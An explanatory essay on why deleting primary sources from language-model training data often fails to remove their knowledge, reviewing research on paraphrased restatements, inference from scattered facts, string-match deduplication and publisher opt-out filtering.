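# Why removing primary sources fails when derivative texts carry the same knowledge

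## Primary sources, derivative texts and three ways of removing them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it web pages, which supplies most of the facts the model can later produce. They would rather exclude some of that text, such as laboratory methods that could help someone build a weapon, or newspaper articles whose publisher objects. They can delete those documents before training starts, but whether this works depends on where else the same knowledge appears. Important knowledge tends to appear in many places, because journalists cover a paper, later papers review it, textbooks include it, and people explain it to each other on forums.

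### How a model takes up a fact

Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* illustrates pretraining with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. Software first converts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given "There are few", it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, "people", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "people" more likely there. It then repeats this for the tokens and documents that follow. Many developers add a shorter, later stage, called annealing or mid-training, with a larger share of high-quality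 or specialised documents.

Pretraining does not store facts according to the document they came from. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and inserted short passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, every 100 training steps. The probability of the right answer jumped after each encounter, then fell as training moved on to other text. If a fact appears often enough, its probability rises more than it falls, and the model eventually starts to give it in answers. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a threshold interval between encounters, beyond which the model forgets each one before the next and never learns the fact, however long training runs.

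Counts from real training data are consistent with this. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of the references against library databases. Across the 16 models in the main analysis, model size and the amount of scholarly writing on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

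Neither count separates originals from retellings. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of citations that a model wrote from memory, hints that models learn much of what they know about a paper from retellings. The model got the details of highly cited papers right more often, and the proposed reason is that those details recur in reference lists, teaching materials and online discussions. That reason is an interpretation of a correlation, since the experiment did not involve removing the reference lists.

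### Why developers take documents out

One reason to remove sources from training data is that the knowledge in them can be dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* for doing this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo safeguards added at the end of training. These safeguards include unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Such knowledge should be harder to train into a model that never learned it than to restore after unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts filtering training data as an effective measure against some unwanted capabilities, but adds that it seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

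The other reason is ownership. Authors and publishers, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their works in training. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked a federal judge in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether such training is fair use, and that the question was still open in mid-November. The companies argue that models learn from the works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products.

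Many publishers opt out of crawling by listing the crawlers they do not want in a file named robots.txt. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports that 60% of reputable news sites with such a file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A developer who honours these files may therefore lose a reputable site's account of an event but still collect less careful accounts from other sites.

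### From exact copy to faint hint

A *primary source* is the document in which a piece of knowledge first appeared, such as a research paper, book or news report. A *derivative text* is a later document that restates, summarises, reviews, explains or republishes the primary source's content.

Suppose a botanist publishes a paper reporting that a certain moss opens its spore capsules at 14 °C. A university server holds an exact copy, and another site has a near-duplicate with small edits, such as a corrected typo. A science magazine republishes two pages under a new headline. A blogger paraphrases the finding, a review article mentions it in half a sentence among forty other mosses, and a grower on a gardening forum uses it to explain to a beginner why nothing happens in a cold greenhouse. The texts furthest from the original are a table of daily temperatures on a hillside and a walker's diary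 noting the days on which the capsules opened there. Together they imply the figure of 14 °C, but neither states it.

Along this range, the original's wording disappears early, but the fact survives almost to the end. A text's practical usefulness follows neither pattern. The grower's forum post may well be more useful than the paper to someone who wants to grow the moss, because it covers the mistakes.

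A text can carry wording, facts and a skill, and it matters which of these a developer wants to remove. Copyright law already makes part of this distinction. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Does Copyright Protect?* explains that copyright does not cover facts, ideas, systems or methods of operation, though it may cover the way someone expresses them. A bare list of ingredients has no protection, but a recipe with substantial literary explanation may have some. A newspaper worried about chatbots reciting its articles is therefore mainly concerned with wording. Someone worried about weapons cares about facts, and more about skill, but not about wording. A firm that wants its confidential process kept out of a model has the same priorities, though its motive is ownership.

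Tests differ in the same way. Chang and colleagues checked separately whether OLMo could complete an exact sentence from an invented passage, a paraphrase of it, and a new sentence that required combining several statements from the passage. Seeing the passage once improved completion of the exact sentence most and of the combined sentence least. Even the combined sentence tests knowledge of facts rather than skill. In biosecurity, tests usually cover *proxy knowledge*, harmless knowledge close to a hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the multiple-choice test they use measures such knowledge and not the ability to do anything dangerous with it, which may also require skills such as using tools.

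A developer who deletes the moss paper and every copy of it can therefore end up with a model that cannot recite the abstract but still gives 14 °C.

### Three removal rules

*Removal by source* deletes documents because of where they come from, such as a publisher or web domain. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied it to a large collection of web pages by dropping every site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, blocked any of a list of AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens. The method takes little compute because it checks only a document's address, but it therefore misses identical text at another address.

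*Removal by string match* deletes text that shares a run of *n* consecutive tokens, an n-gram, with a target passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage *x* as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. To remove *x*, the paper slides a window as long as *x* over the whole dataset and deletes the window's text wherever it shares an n-gram with *x*. If *n* equals the length of the passage, this removes only exact copies. A smaller *n* also catches near-duplicates, and a very small one starts to delete unrelated text that happens to use a common phrase. But no sensible *n* would match "opens its spore capsules at 14 °C" with the paraphrase "won't do a thing until it's fourteen degrees out".

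Developers also routinely match strings to reduce repeated text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sequences with duplicate or near-duplicate wording before training so that the model would memorise less.

*Removal by content* deletes any document, whatever its source, that a keyword list or a classifier (a small model trained to sort texts) marks as being about the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues use both, sending documents with at least two listed terms to a classifier that decides whether to remove them. Filtering can also remove individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced the unwanted capability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other capabilities.

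Of the three rules, only removal by content is designed to catch paraphrases and forum explanations. It requires judging what a text is about, so the filter can miss unwanted documents or remove wanted ones. *Recall* is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of caught documents that are unwanted.

### One fact in 201 documents

Suppose the paper and 200 other documents in the training data state the moss's temperature. Thirty of the 200 reprint the paper's sentence, and the other 170 paraphrase it.

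| Rule | Documents deleted | Statements of the fact left |
|---|---|---|
| By source (the paper only) | 1 | 200 |
| By string match (the paper's sentence) | 31 | 170 |
| By content, with 98% recall | about 197 | about 4 |

The last row is the 2% of the 201 documents that the filter missed. If the filter had to delete 400 documents to catch the other 197, its precision was about 49%, and the rest of what it deleted was perhaps harmless writing about ferns. Real filters may catch well under 98% of the documents they target.

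Reducing the number of statements from 201 to 200 barely changes how often the fact appears during pretraining, but reducing it to four spaces the appearances roughly fifty times further apart, quite possibly beyond the threshold that Chang and colleagues infer.

Kandpal and colleagues came close to testing the extreme case. They sampled trivia questions, deleted every document they had counted as relevant to them (about 30% of the dataset) and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original, which was trained on the full dataset, on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the original already got most of those wrong.

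The arithmetic is still only a guide, partly because Kandpal and colleagues' counts are rough. When they read 300 of the "relevant" documents, a third contained enough to answer the question. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks how often a model meets each fact in training, confirms that models learn frequent facts better, but also finds that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets. It may also matter when in training a fact first appears. A model might or might not learn a fact from four surviving statements.

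The example also assumes that many people have repeated the fact, which is not true of plenty of facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers with AI opt-outs, about 30% of the set at that stage, because the answers to niche questions might appear on very few websites. When a fact appears on only one or two sites, removing those sources can be enough.

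### When the model still knows

Suppose the developer carries out the removal, trains the model and asks it when the moss opens its capsules, and the model answers "14 °C". This could have happened in at least five ways.

1. Missed copies. The original's own wording is still in the data, as a mirror, a near-duplicate or a republished article. Fan and colleagues found New York Times text in their filtered collection because other sites had republished it.
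2. Derivative texts in new words. The copies are gone, and the model learned the fact from the blogger, the review article or the forum.
3. Inference from related facts. No remaining document states the answer, but several together imply it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning when the facts lie scattered over the training documents and none of them is in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained further on nothing but distances between "City 50337" and known cities could name the place as Paris, though success on such tasks was unreliable, particularly for smaller models.
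4. Shortcuts in the test. On the four-option biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, where blind guessing would score 25%.
5. Text looked up at the time of use. A model with a search tool can read the answer off a web page. Evaluators therefore distinguish *closed-book* tests, which a model answers from its weights alone, from *open-book* tests, in which it receives or can look up relevant text.

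A score that stays high after removal could result from any of these or a mixture, so it does not by itself show that derivative texts are the cause. A low score also needs careful interpretation, because it may reflect poor *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do.

Some of the five are fairly easy to check. A closed-book test rules out looked-up text, and showing a model the answer options without the question measures the effect of shortcuts. Searching the training data for the original's n-grams finds most missed copies. Distinguishing restatement from inference is harder because it requires pretraining another model with the restatements also removed, which is expensive.

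## Experiments on learning facts from restatements and scattered hints

Most researchers avoid that expense by writing their own restatements of facts a model does not know yet and training the model on them, rather than deleting restatements from real training data. They then know exactly which texts about those facts the model has seen, and can vary one thing at a time.

### One biography or five

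Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. In the basic version, a program wrote one six-sentence biography per person, always giving the facts in that order. The researchers trained a small model on only these biographies, going through them hundreds of times. They then *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples, using questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they tested whether the model could answer the same questions about the other half, for whom it had been trained only on the biographies.

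The model reproduced the biographies almost without error but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Many of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the person's name. A model five times larger also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the data. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Each kind of variation also helped on its own. Accuracy was 41% with five wordings in a fixed order and 70% with five shuffles of the same six sentences.

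To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity at a particular word. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe could not identify the employer until just before it appeared in the text. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe identified the employer almost every time before any of the six facts had appeared. The first model had apparently learned something like "whoever was born on this date in this city and studied this subject works at this company". That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name.

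If web text works the same way, a model learns less from the reprints that string matching removes than from the paraphrases it leaves, which teach the model to use the fact.

The 9.7% figure should still not reassure a developer whose unwanted fact survives in a single wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about these new people only. Accuracy on people with just one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Adding general English text instead did not have this effect, so the additional material has to resemble the poorly covered material. A model trained on varied descriptions of hundreds of mosses may therefore make good use of a single sentence about another one. Including questions and answers in the pretraining data, a format common on web forums, also helped.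 When the researchers mixed in questions about half the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, who had one biography each.

These results call for caution because the models train on every biography hundreds of times, while a web document may appear once or twice in pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) nevertheless adapts the design because no fact about an invented person follows from any other, so a correct answer has to come from recall rather than reasoning.

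Allen-Zhu and Li advised developers to rewrite important but rare documents before pretraining, and developers now rewrite web text on a large scale. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models on Nemotron-CC, a quality-filtered web collection that includes text rewritten by a language model. Nvidia reports that models trained on Nemotron-CC scored 3 and 7 points higher, averaged over ten tests, than models of the same size trained on two filtered collections without rewriting. Rewriting may not explain the whole gain, since the collections also differ in how they filter. But rewriting pages produces derivative texts, so an unwanted page that the filter misses can appear in the training data in several wordings.

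### Restating a small library

Invented biographies are very simple texts. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used 265 real articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. The model, Llama 3 8B, had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Without access to the texts, it answered 39.49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

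Training the model further on the 265 texts themselves made it worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on such a narrow collection damaged the model's general English, and that the texts present each piece of knowledge in too few ways.

They then had GPT-4 restate the texts using a method they call EntiGraph. GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a text, then uses the original to write new passages about how two or three of them relate to each other. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 for every token of the source. They trained Llama 3 on these passages and some general web text, but not the originals, and its closed-book accuracy rose to 56.22%. Without this training, the model scored 60.35% when it could look up passages from the originals. The restatements alone therefore provided about 80% of the benefit of access to the books.

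Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of restated text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Having GPT-4 repeatedly paraphrase the texts worked much less well. The researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases because accuracy was clearly growing more slowly than with EntiGraph.

The likely reason is that a paraphrase keeps the arrangement of its source. Suppose a book links a doctor to a village in one chapter and the village to a flood in another. A paraphrase leaves the two links chapters apart, but a passage about the doctor and the flood puts them side by side. Yang and colleagues turned this into a small mathematical model, in which training simply memorises every pair of things that some text connects. After *t* rounds of writing new passages, the share of all pairs that the model knows is roughly

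$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of pairs that the source connects outright, and *C* governs how many more can be reached through chains of stated connections. A proportion μ(*k*) of the missing pairs are of kind *k*, and *a*<sub>k</sub> is the chance that one round supplies a given pair of that kind. As the rounds go on, the sum shrinks towards zero and knowledge levels off at about *p* + *C*. This is a ceiling because restatements, however many, can add only what follows from the source. The curve fits the measured accuracies closely.

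### Letting the model choose how to study

The most thorough follow-up is *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* by Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025). They asked a model to propose ways of studying a document, such as a timeline, an analogy or a self-test, and then carry out each one, rather than prescribing one way to restate it. They tested the result on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. All the methods compared used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

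| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.42% |
| The Wikipedia articles, repeated | 15.92% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.87% |
| Active Reading | 66.25% |
| No further training, but with the article in the prompt | 65.85% |

Lin and colleagues point out that this information appears several times in every mainstream model's pretraining data. Llama still answered only 7% of the questions correctly, partly because the question writers chose ones that models tend to fail. Having the original in the training data evidently does little by itself to teach a model facts like these.

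The model scored 66.25% with information about the kind of test to come and 63.33% without it, so coaching seems to explain little of the result.

The number of answers each method's text contained does not seem to explain why some methods scored better. Lin and colleagues checked 100 of the questions and found that every method soon produced text containing most of the answers. Generated questions and answers covered the most, but scored well below Active Reading. The methods differed more in how much their texts resembled each other. Paraphrases of one article shared more word sequences than Active Reading's texts did. This agrees with the results from the biographies and EntiGraph, but it is a correlation across a handful of methods, and the researchers offer the link between varied text and better scores as a hypothesis.

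The gains shrink when the model has more to learn. Adding 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia documents cut accuracy substantially, until the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 7.3% to 23.5% on SimpleQA, the full set from which they had drawn their obscure questions. Llama's 405-billion-parameter version scored 17.1%. On Natural Questions, which asks about more familiar things, the score rose only from 29.0% to 31.2%, plausibly because the web already restates familiar facts in many ways, so a trillion more tokens of restatement added little.

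### How much the number of mentions matters

In real training data, facts that appear in more documents are usually also worded in more ways. Kandpal and colleagues measured only the number of documents. People who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so difficulty does not explain why models do badly on rare facts.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared five large text collections, including Wikipedia and several scraped from the web. A fact with many relevant documents in one collection tended to have many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A developer who replaces one collection with another will therefore usually get the same well-known facts back.

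Their retraining test, in which deleting the relevant documents lowered accuracy on well-covered questions, is the best evidence here that more mentions cause higher accuracy. It used 100 questions from each frequency band, starting with questions that had fewer than ten relevant documents. The retrained model also had fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse at everything, so the researchers compared it with the original only on these questions. But the deletions removed both originals and retellings, so the test cannot show how much the retellings contributed.

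In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend across model sizes and estimated that a BLOOM model would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions. Restating the documents has proved much more efficient than adding parameters, since it let the small Wikipedia model outperform one fifty times its size. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review later work in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and argue that common evaluation practices obscure how models do on rare knowledge. A developer who checks a filtered model only with broad tests could therefore miss whether rare facts were lost or survived.

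Researchers can also control how often a model sees a fact during pretraining. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens that included texts about invented things. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to certain facts from these texts, then adjusted how often the texts appeared to keep that probability near a target. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly, though the texts made up only 26 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the data. A model can thus learn a fact from a tiny share of its training data, provided the fact keeps recurring.

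### Working out a city from distances

Unlike in the earlier experiments, no training document in *Connecting the Dots*, which includes the experiment with "City 50337", states the fact to be learned. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five numbered ones, which were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city it was paired with, because a short distance to a neighbour would have revealed the answer. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

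The fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked which city the number stood for. They could also use the answer to pick out the local food, putting 57% of the probability on it when the other options were foods from neighbouring countries.

This was one of five tasks.

| Task | What the training documents contained | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
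| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it was | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models the probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% one |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic rules | The rule, written as code | Right for most simple rules, weak on more complex ones |
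| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two rules, with no name for either | Which two rules were in use | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, on average |

The researchers also put up to 200 of the same documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing, and it did worse than after fine-tuning. They infer that the fine-tuned model worked out the hidden facts during training, not when answering. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave it.

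The results varied between training runs and with the phrasing of the question, especially for the more complicated tasks. The paper concludes that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this where it would matter for safety. The experiment also gave the model more to work with than the moss example does. The model saw about 5,000 measurements of each city, all in similar form and labelled with the same number, and it already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to recognise something familiar. In the moss example, the temperature table and the walker's diary are two unlabelled documents among billions, and nothing else the model knows would supply the 14 °C. *Connecting the Dots* shows that a model can learn a fact even when every statement of it has been deleted, but gives little idea of how often that happens with ordinary web pages.

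### Joining two separate facts

Two leftover documents can also imply a third fact when each supplies one link of a chain. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented couples. In one training document, Russ is married to Hay, and in another, Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question was which city Russ's spouse was born in. The researchers trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of every fact, and showed them worked answers to the same type of question about 450 other couples.

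All four models learned the separate facts. They generally combined the facts correctly when they could write out the steps first, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues tried forcing the models to store the two facts in the right order internally and, separately, rewarding them for identifying the spouse, but neither helped. They guess that the model learns "Hay" both as an answer to produce and as a name to look things up by, and that the two do not connect unless the word appears in the text.

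Llama 3 did better in easier conditions. It could sometimes answer at once when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when only one was new, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and it knew the other from pretraining, such as who created that language. Accuracy in the second case averaged about 20%. That case is more relevant to filtering, because a model that learns an unfamiliar fact the filter missed will usually already know many others.

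Allen-Zhu found the same weakness when the facts were in the prompt. Given three people's birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", models of up to 8 billion parameters had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. None reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50%, against 33% for chance, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between. The models had only been pretrained, on one or two trillion tokens, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

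Newer and larger models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding rubidium's atomic number to 1900, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four steps. The two newer models did best when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which apparently let them do more computation before answering. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-step questions right.

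There is a small chance that the Gemini figures are too high. Nobody can switch off that model's written reasoning entirely, so Greenblatt had to discard answers with visible reasoning and might have missed some. The models had also learned the facts in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that models fail to combine two newly taught facts. It does show that the weakness of older models was not a fixed limit.

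The ban on written reasoning is artificial for someone removing knowledge, because users normally let a model write out its reasoning. When allowed to do so, the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment could join facts they had learned separately. Knowing which facts to join is still difficult. A question about the city where Russ's spouse was born makes clear which facts are needed. "When does this moss open its capsules?" doesn't mention a hillside or a diary, so the model would have to recall both unprompted.

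### Thorough restatements and ordinary web pages

The restatement experiments show how much a model can learn from derivative texts under very favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li made sure that every biography contained all six facts, including the more natural ones that a language model wrote. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full text and had it go through the people, places and concepts in pairs and threes. Lin and colleagues generated several hundred thousand words for each Wikipedia article, far more than anyone writes about an ordinary research paper.

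People who write about a paper on the web also choose what to include. A journalist reports the headline result and skips the method, a review article gives the paper half a sentence, and either may get a figure wrong. A hundred such texts may all repeat the same one or two facts, in the kind of varied wording that helped models learn in the experiments. They could teach a model those facts very well and almost nothing else from the paper. If the texts neither mention nor imply how long the botanist dried the capsules, more summaries of the same kind will not supply that detail.

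## Retraining models without the original passages or publishers

The experiments so far add restatements to a model's training data, but a developer who removes sources is taking text out. The most direct way to test the effect of removal is to train the same model with and without the originals and compare the results. The few groups that have done this used fairly small models.

### Deleting passages a model can recite

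Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, and it produced exactly the next 25 for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted these 50-token passages from the whole collection, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and tested it on the same passages.

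They did this with four model sizes and four string-match filters. One filter matched only exact copies, and the other three matched text that shares a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a passage.

| Model size | Passages recited before deletion | Still recited, exact copies deleted | 20-token matches deleted | 10-token matches deleted | 5-token matches deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
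| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of all training text deleted (approximate) | | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 31% |

Larger models recited more passages to begin with, but above the smallest size the share that survived deletion hardly changed.

Many of the passages that survived exact deletion are templates, such as a genealogy site's introduction to a surname, where only the name changes from page to page. Others are standard definitions, such as one of dyslexia, that many sites seem to copy from one another. Searching the training data for near matches is slow, so Liu and colleagues did it for only six surviving passages, and they found near-duplicates of all six. One passage was the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, and one of its near-duplicates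 had an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public".

The strictest filter leaves mostly text that a model can continue without having seen that particular copy, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. This reading is supported by an older model trained on different data, which could also complete more of the remaining passages as the filter got stricter. But the model also correctly continued a numbered list of U.S. presidents and their terms of office from Jefferson onwards, although the filter had removed every stretch of text that shared five or more tokens with the passage. It had presumably learned the names and dates from pages that present them differently, which would mean the facts survived in derivative texts, even though the experiment was designed to test wording.

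Liu and colleagues' 40% figure covers only passages that the first model could already recite, not every text a developer might delete. Models mostly recite text that occurs many times. The tested passages also all came from the start of a document, where templates are common. A retrained model would be much less likely to recite a deleted paragraph from the middle of a research paper with a single copy online.

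String matching works rather well for wording if the filter is strict enough. Deleting 10-token matches removed 1.6% of the training text and left the 1.6-billion-parameter model able to recite only 2.6% of the passages. Deleting 5-token matches cut recitation to 1.1% but removed almost a third of the training text.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion test with OLMo-2-1B, in the same training run as their experiment on how often a fact has to recur. They replaced every training sequence that contained any of 1,000 passages the original model could reproduce, and checked that none of their other experiments put the passages back. The new model still reproduced 74.4% of them.

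The figure is probably higher than Liu and colleagues' because many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate. A common licence header starts with a year and a copyright holder, so deleting the 2013 version leaves the versions from other years. The replication shows that the effect also occurs in a different model trained on six times as much text. But Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try stricter filters, and licences are about the easiest passages for a model to recover from near-duplicates.

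### Leaving out the sites that opt out

A newspaper wants all its articles left out, not just the passages a model can recite. Fan and colleagues measured how respecting such wishes affects test scores. Their *data compliance gap* is the difference in scores between a model trained on all the data and an otherwise identical model trained without the sites that block AI crawlers, which held 8% of the tokens. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, also from FineWeb-Edu.

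On ten standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and language understanding, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

These averages are less reassuring than they look, because the models were barely better than guessing on some of the tests. On a common-sense test with five options per question, all three scored between 20% and 21%. The small lead of the model without opted-out sites comes entirely from a test with two options per question, on which it scored 57.5% and the full model 52.2%. Without that test, the full model leads by 0.3 points, and neither lead means much. The models did clearly better than guessing on easy school science, where they scored 70.0%, 69.1% and 69.1%, but textbooks,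 worksheets and forums repeat that kind of knowledge so often that removing a few publishers should hardly affect the scores.

Questions about current affairs are a better test of what newspapers contribute. Fan and colleagues used two sets of these questions, one about facts that had changed over time and one about political claims. They saw no drop on either, even when the training data excluded the 1,158 news publishers. They attribute this to other sites republishing the articles or reporting the same facts.

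The training data supports the first half of this explanation. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. After the removal, 0.267% still did, about three quarters of the original share. One match was an unrelated site's full copy of a Times article about a quantum computing laboratory, and another was a long quotation in a news story. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. Much of that site's text is republished from elsewhere, such as a Stanford press release and an Associated Press report, so deleting the site left other copies in place.

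The missing comparison is a model trained without the reprints and retellings too, which would require removing text by content. Without that model, nobody can tell whether these texts kept the scores up or whether the tests never depended on newspapers. The questions about changing facts come from edits to Wikipedia articles, so newspapers were probably never the only source of the answers.

### Where removing publishers seems to cost something

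In the same study, however, the model trained without opted-out sites did noticeably worse after 100 billion tokens on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites contain many tables, and that news articles help a model resist falsehoods. The gap was smaller in models trained for longer.

They also took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion, adding back the opted-out pages on one subject at a time.

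| Pages put back | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Claims about public health and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Medicine | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |

The medical pages raised both scores more than the pages on other subjects did. The medical sites included research publishers such as BioMed Central and JAMA Network, whose papers contain details that retellings tend to omit.

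But the PubMedQA gain is small. The answer to each question is yes, no or maybe, and always answering "yes" scores about 55%. All the reported scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. A gain of 1.6 points would then be eight questions, less than the sampling error of about two points on each score. In the same comparison with a model trained on only 100 billion tokens, adding medical pages lowered the PubMedQA score from 57.4% to 57.0%. Scores on the second medical test rose in both comparisons, which makes a real effect more likely. Even then, the amount of medical text could be the reason, since the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science.

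The test most relevant to newspapers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly. The model without opted-out sites answered 27.5%, and the one that also lacked the news publishers answered 27.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model loses some knowledge specific to these articles when the sources are removed. These scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The drop from 28.9% to 27.5% is only 14 questions, or 1.4 points, which is about the same as the sampling error on each score.

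Two other scores on the same questions do not fit the conclusion well. When the researchers put all the removed pages back for the last 10 billion tokens of training, the model scored 26.9%, lower than without them. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites scored 30.2%, higher than the model trained on 100 billion tokens with them. The model trained on more tokens may have learned more of the facts from other sites, or become better at ruling out unlikely answers.

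Without seeing the articles, two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, answered 91.7% and 89.8% of these questions correctly. They might have learned the answers from the Times, from reprints or from other papers' coverage of the same events, or they might have worked some of them out from the options. Telling these explanations apart would require training two large models, one with the Times and one without.

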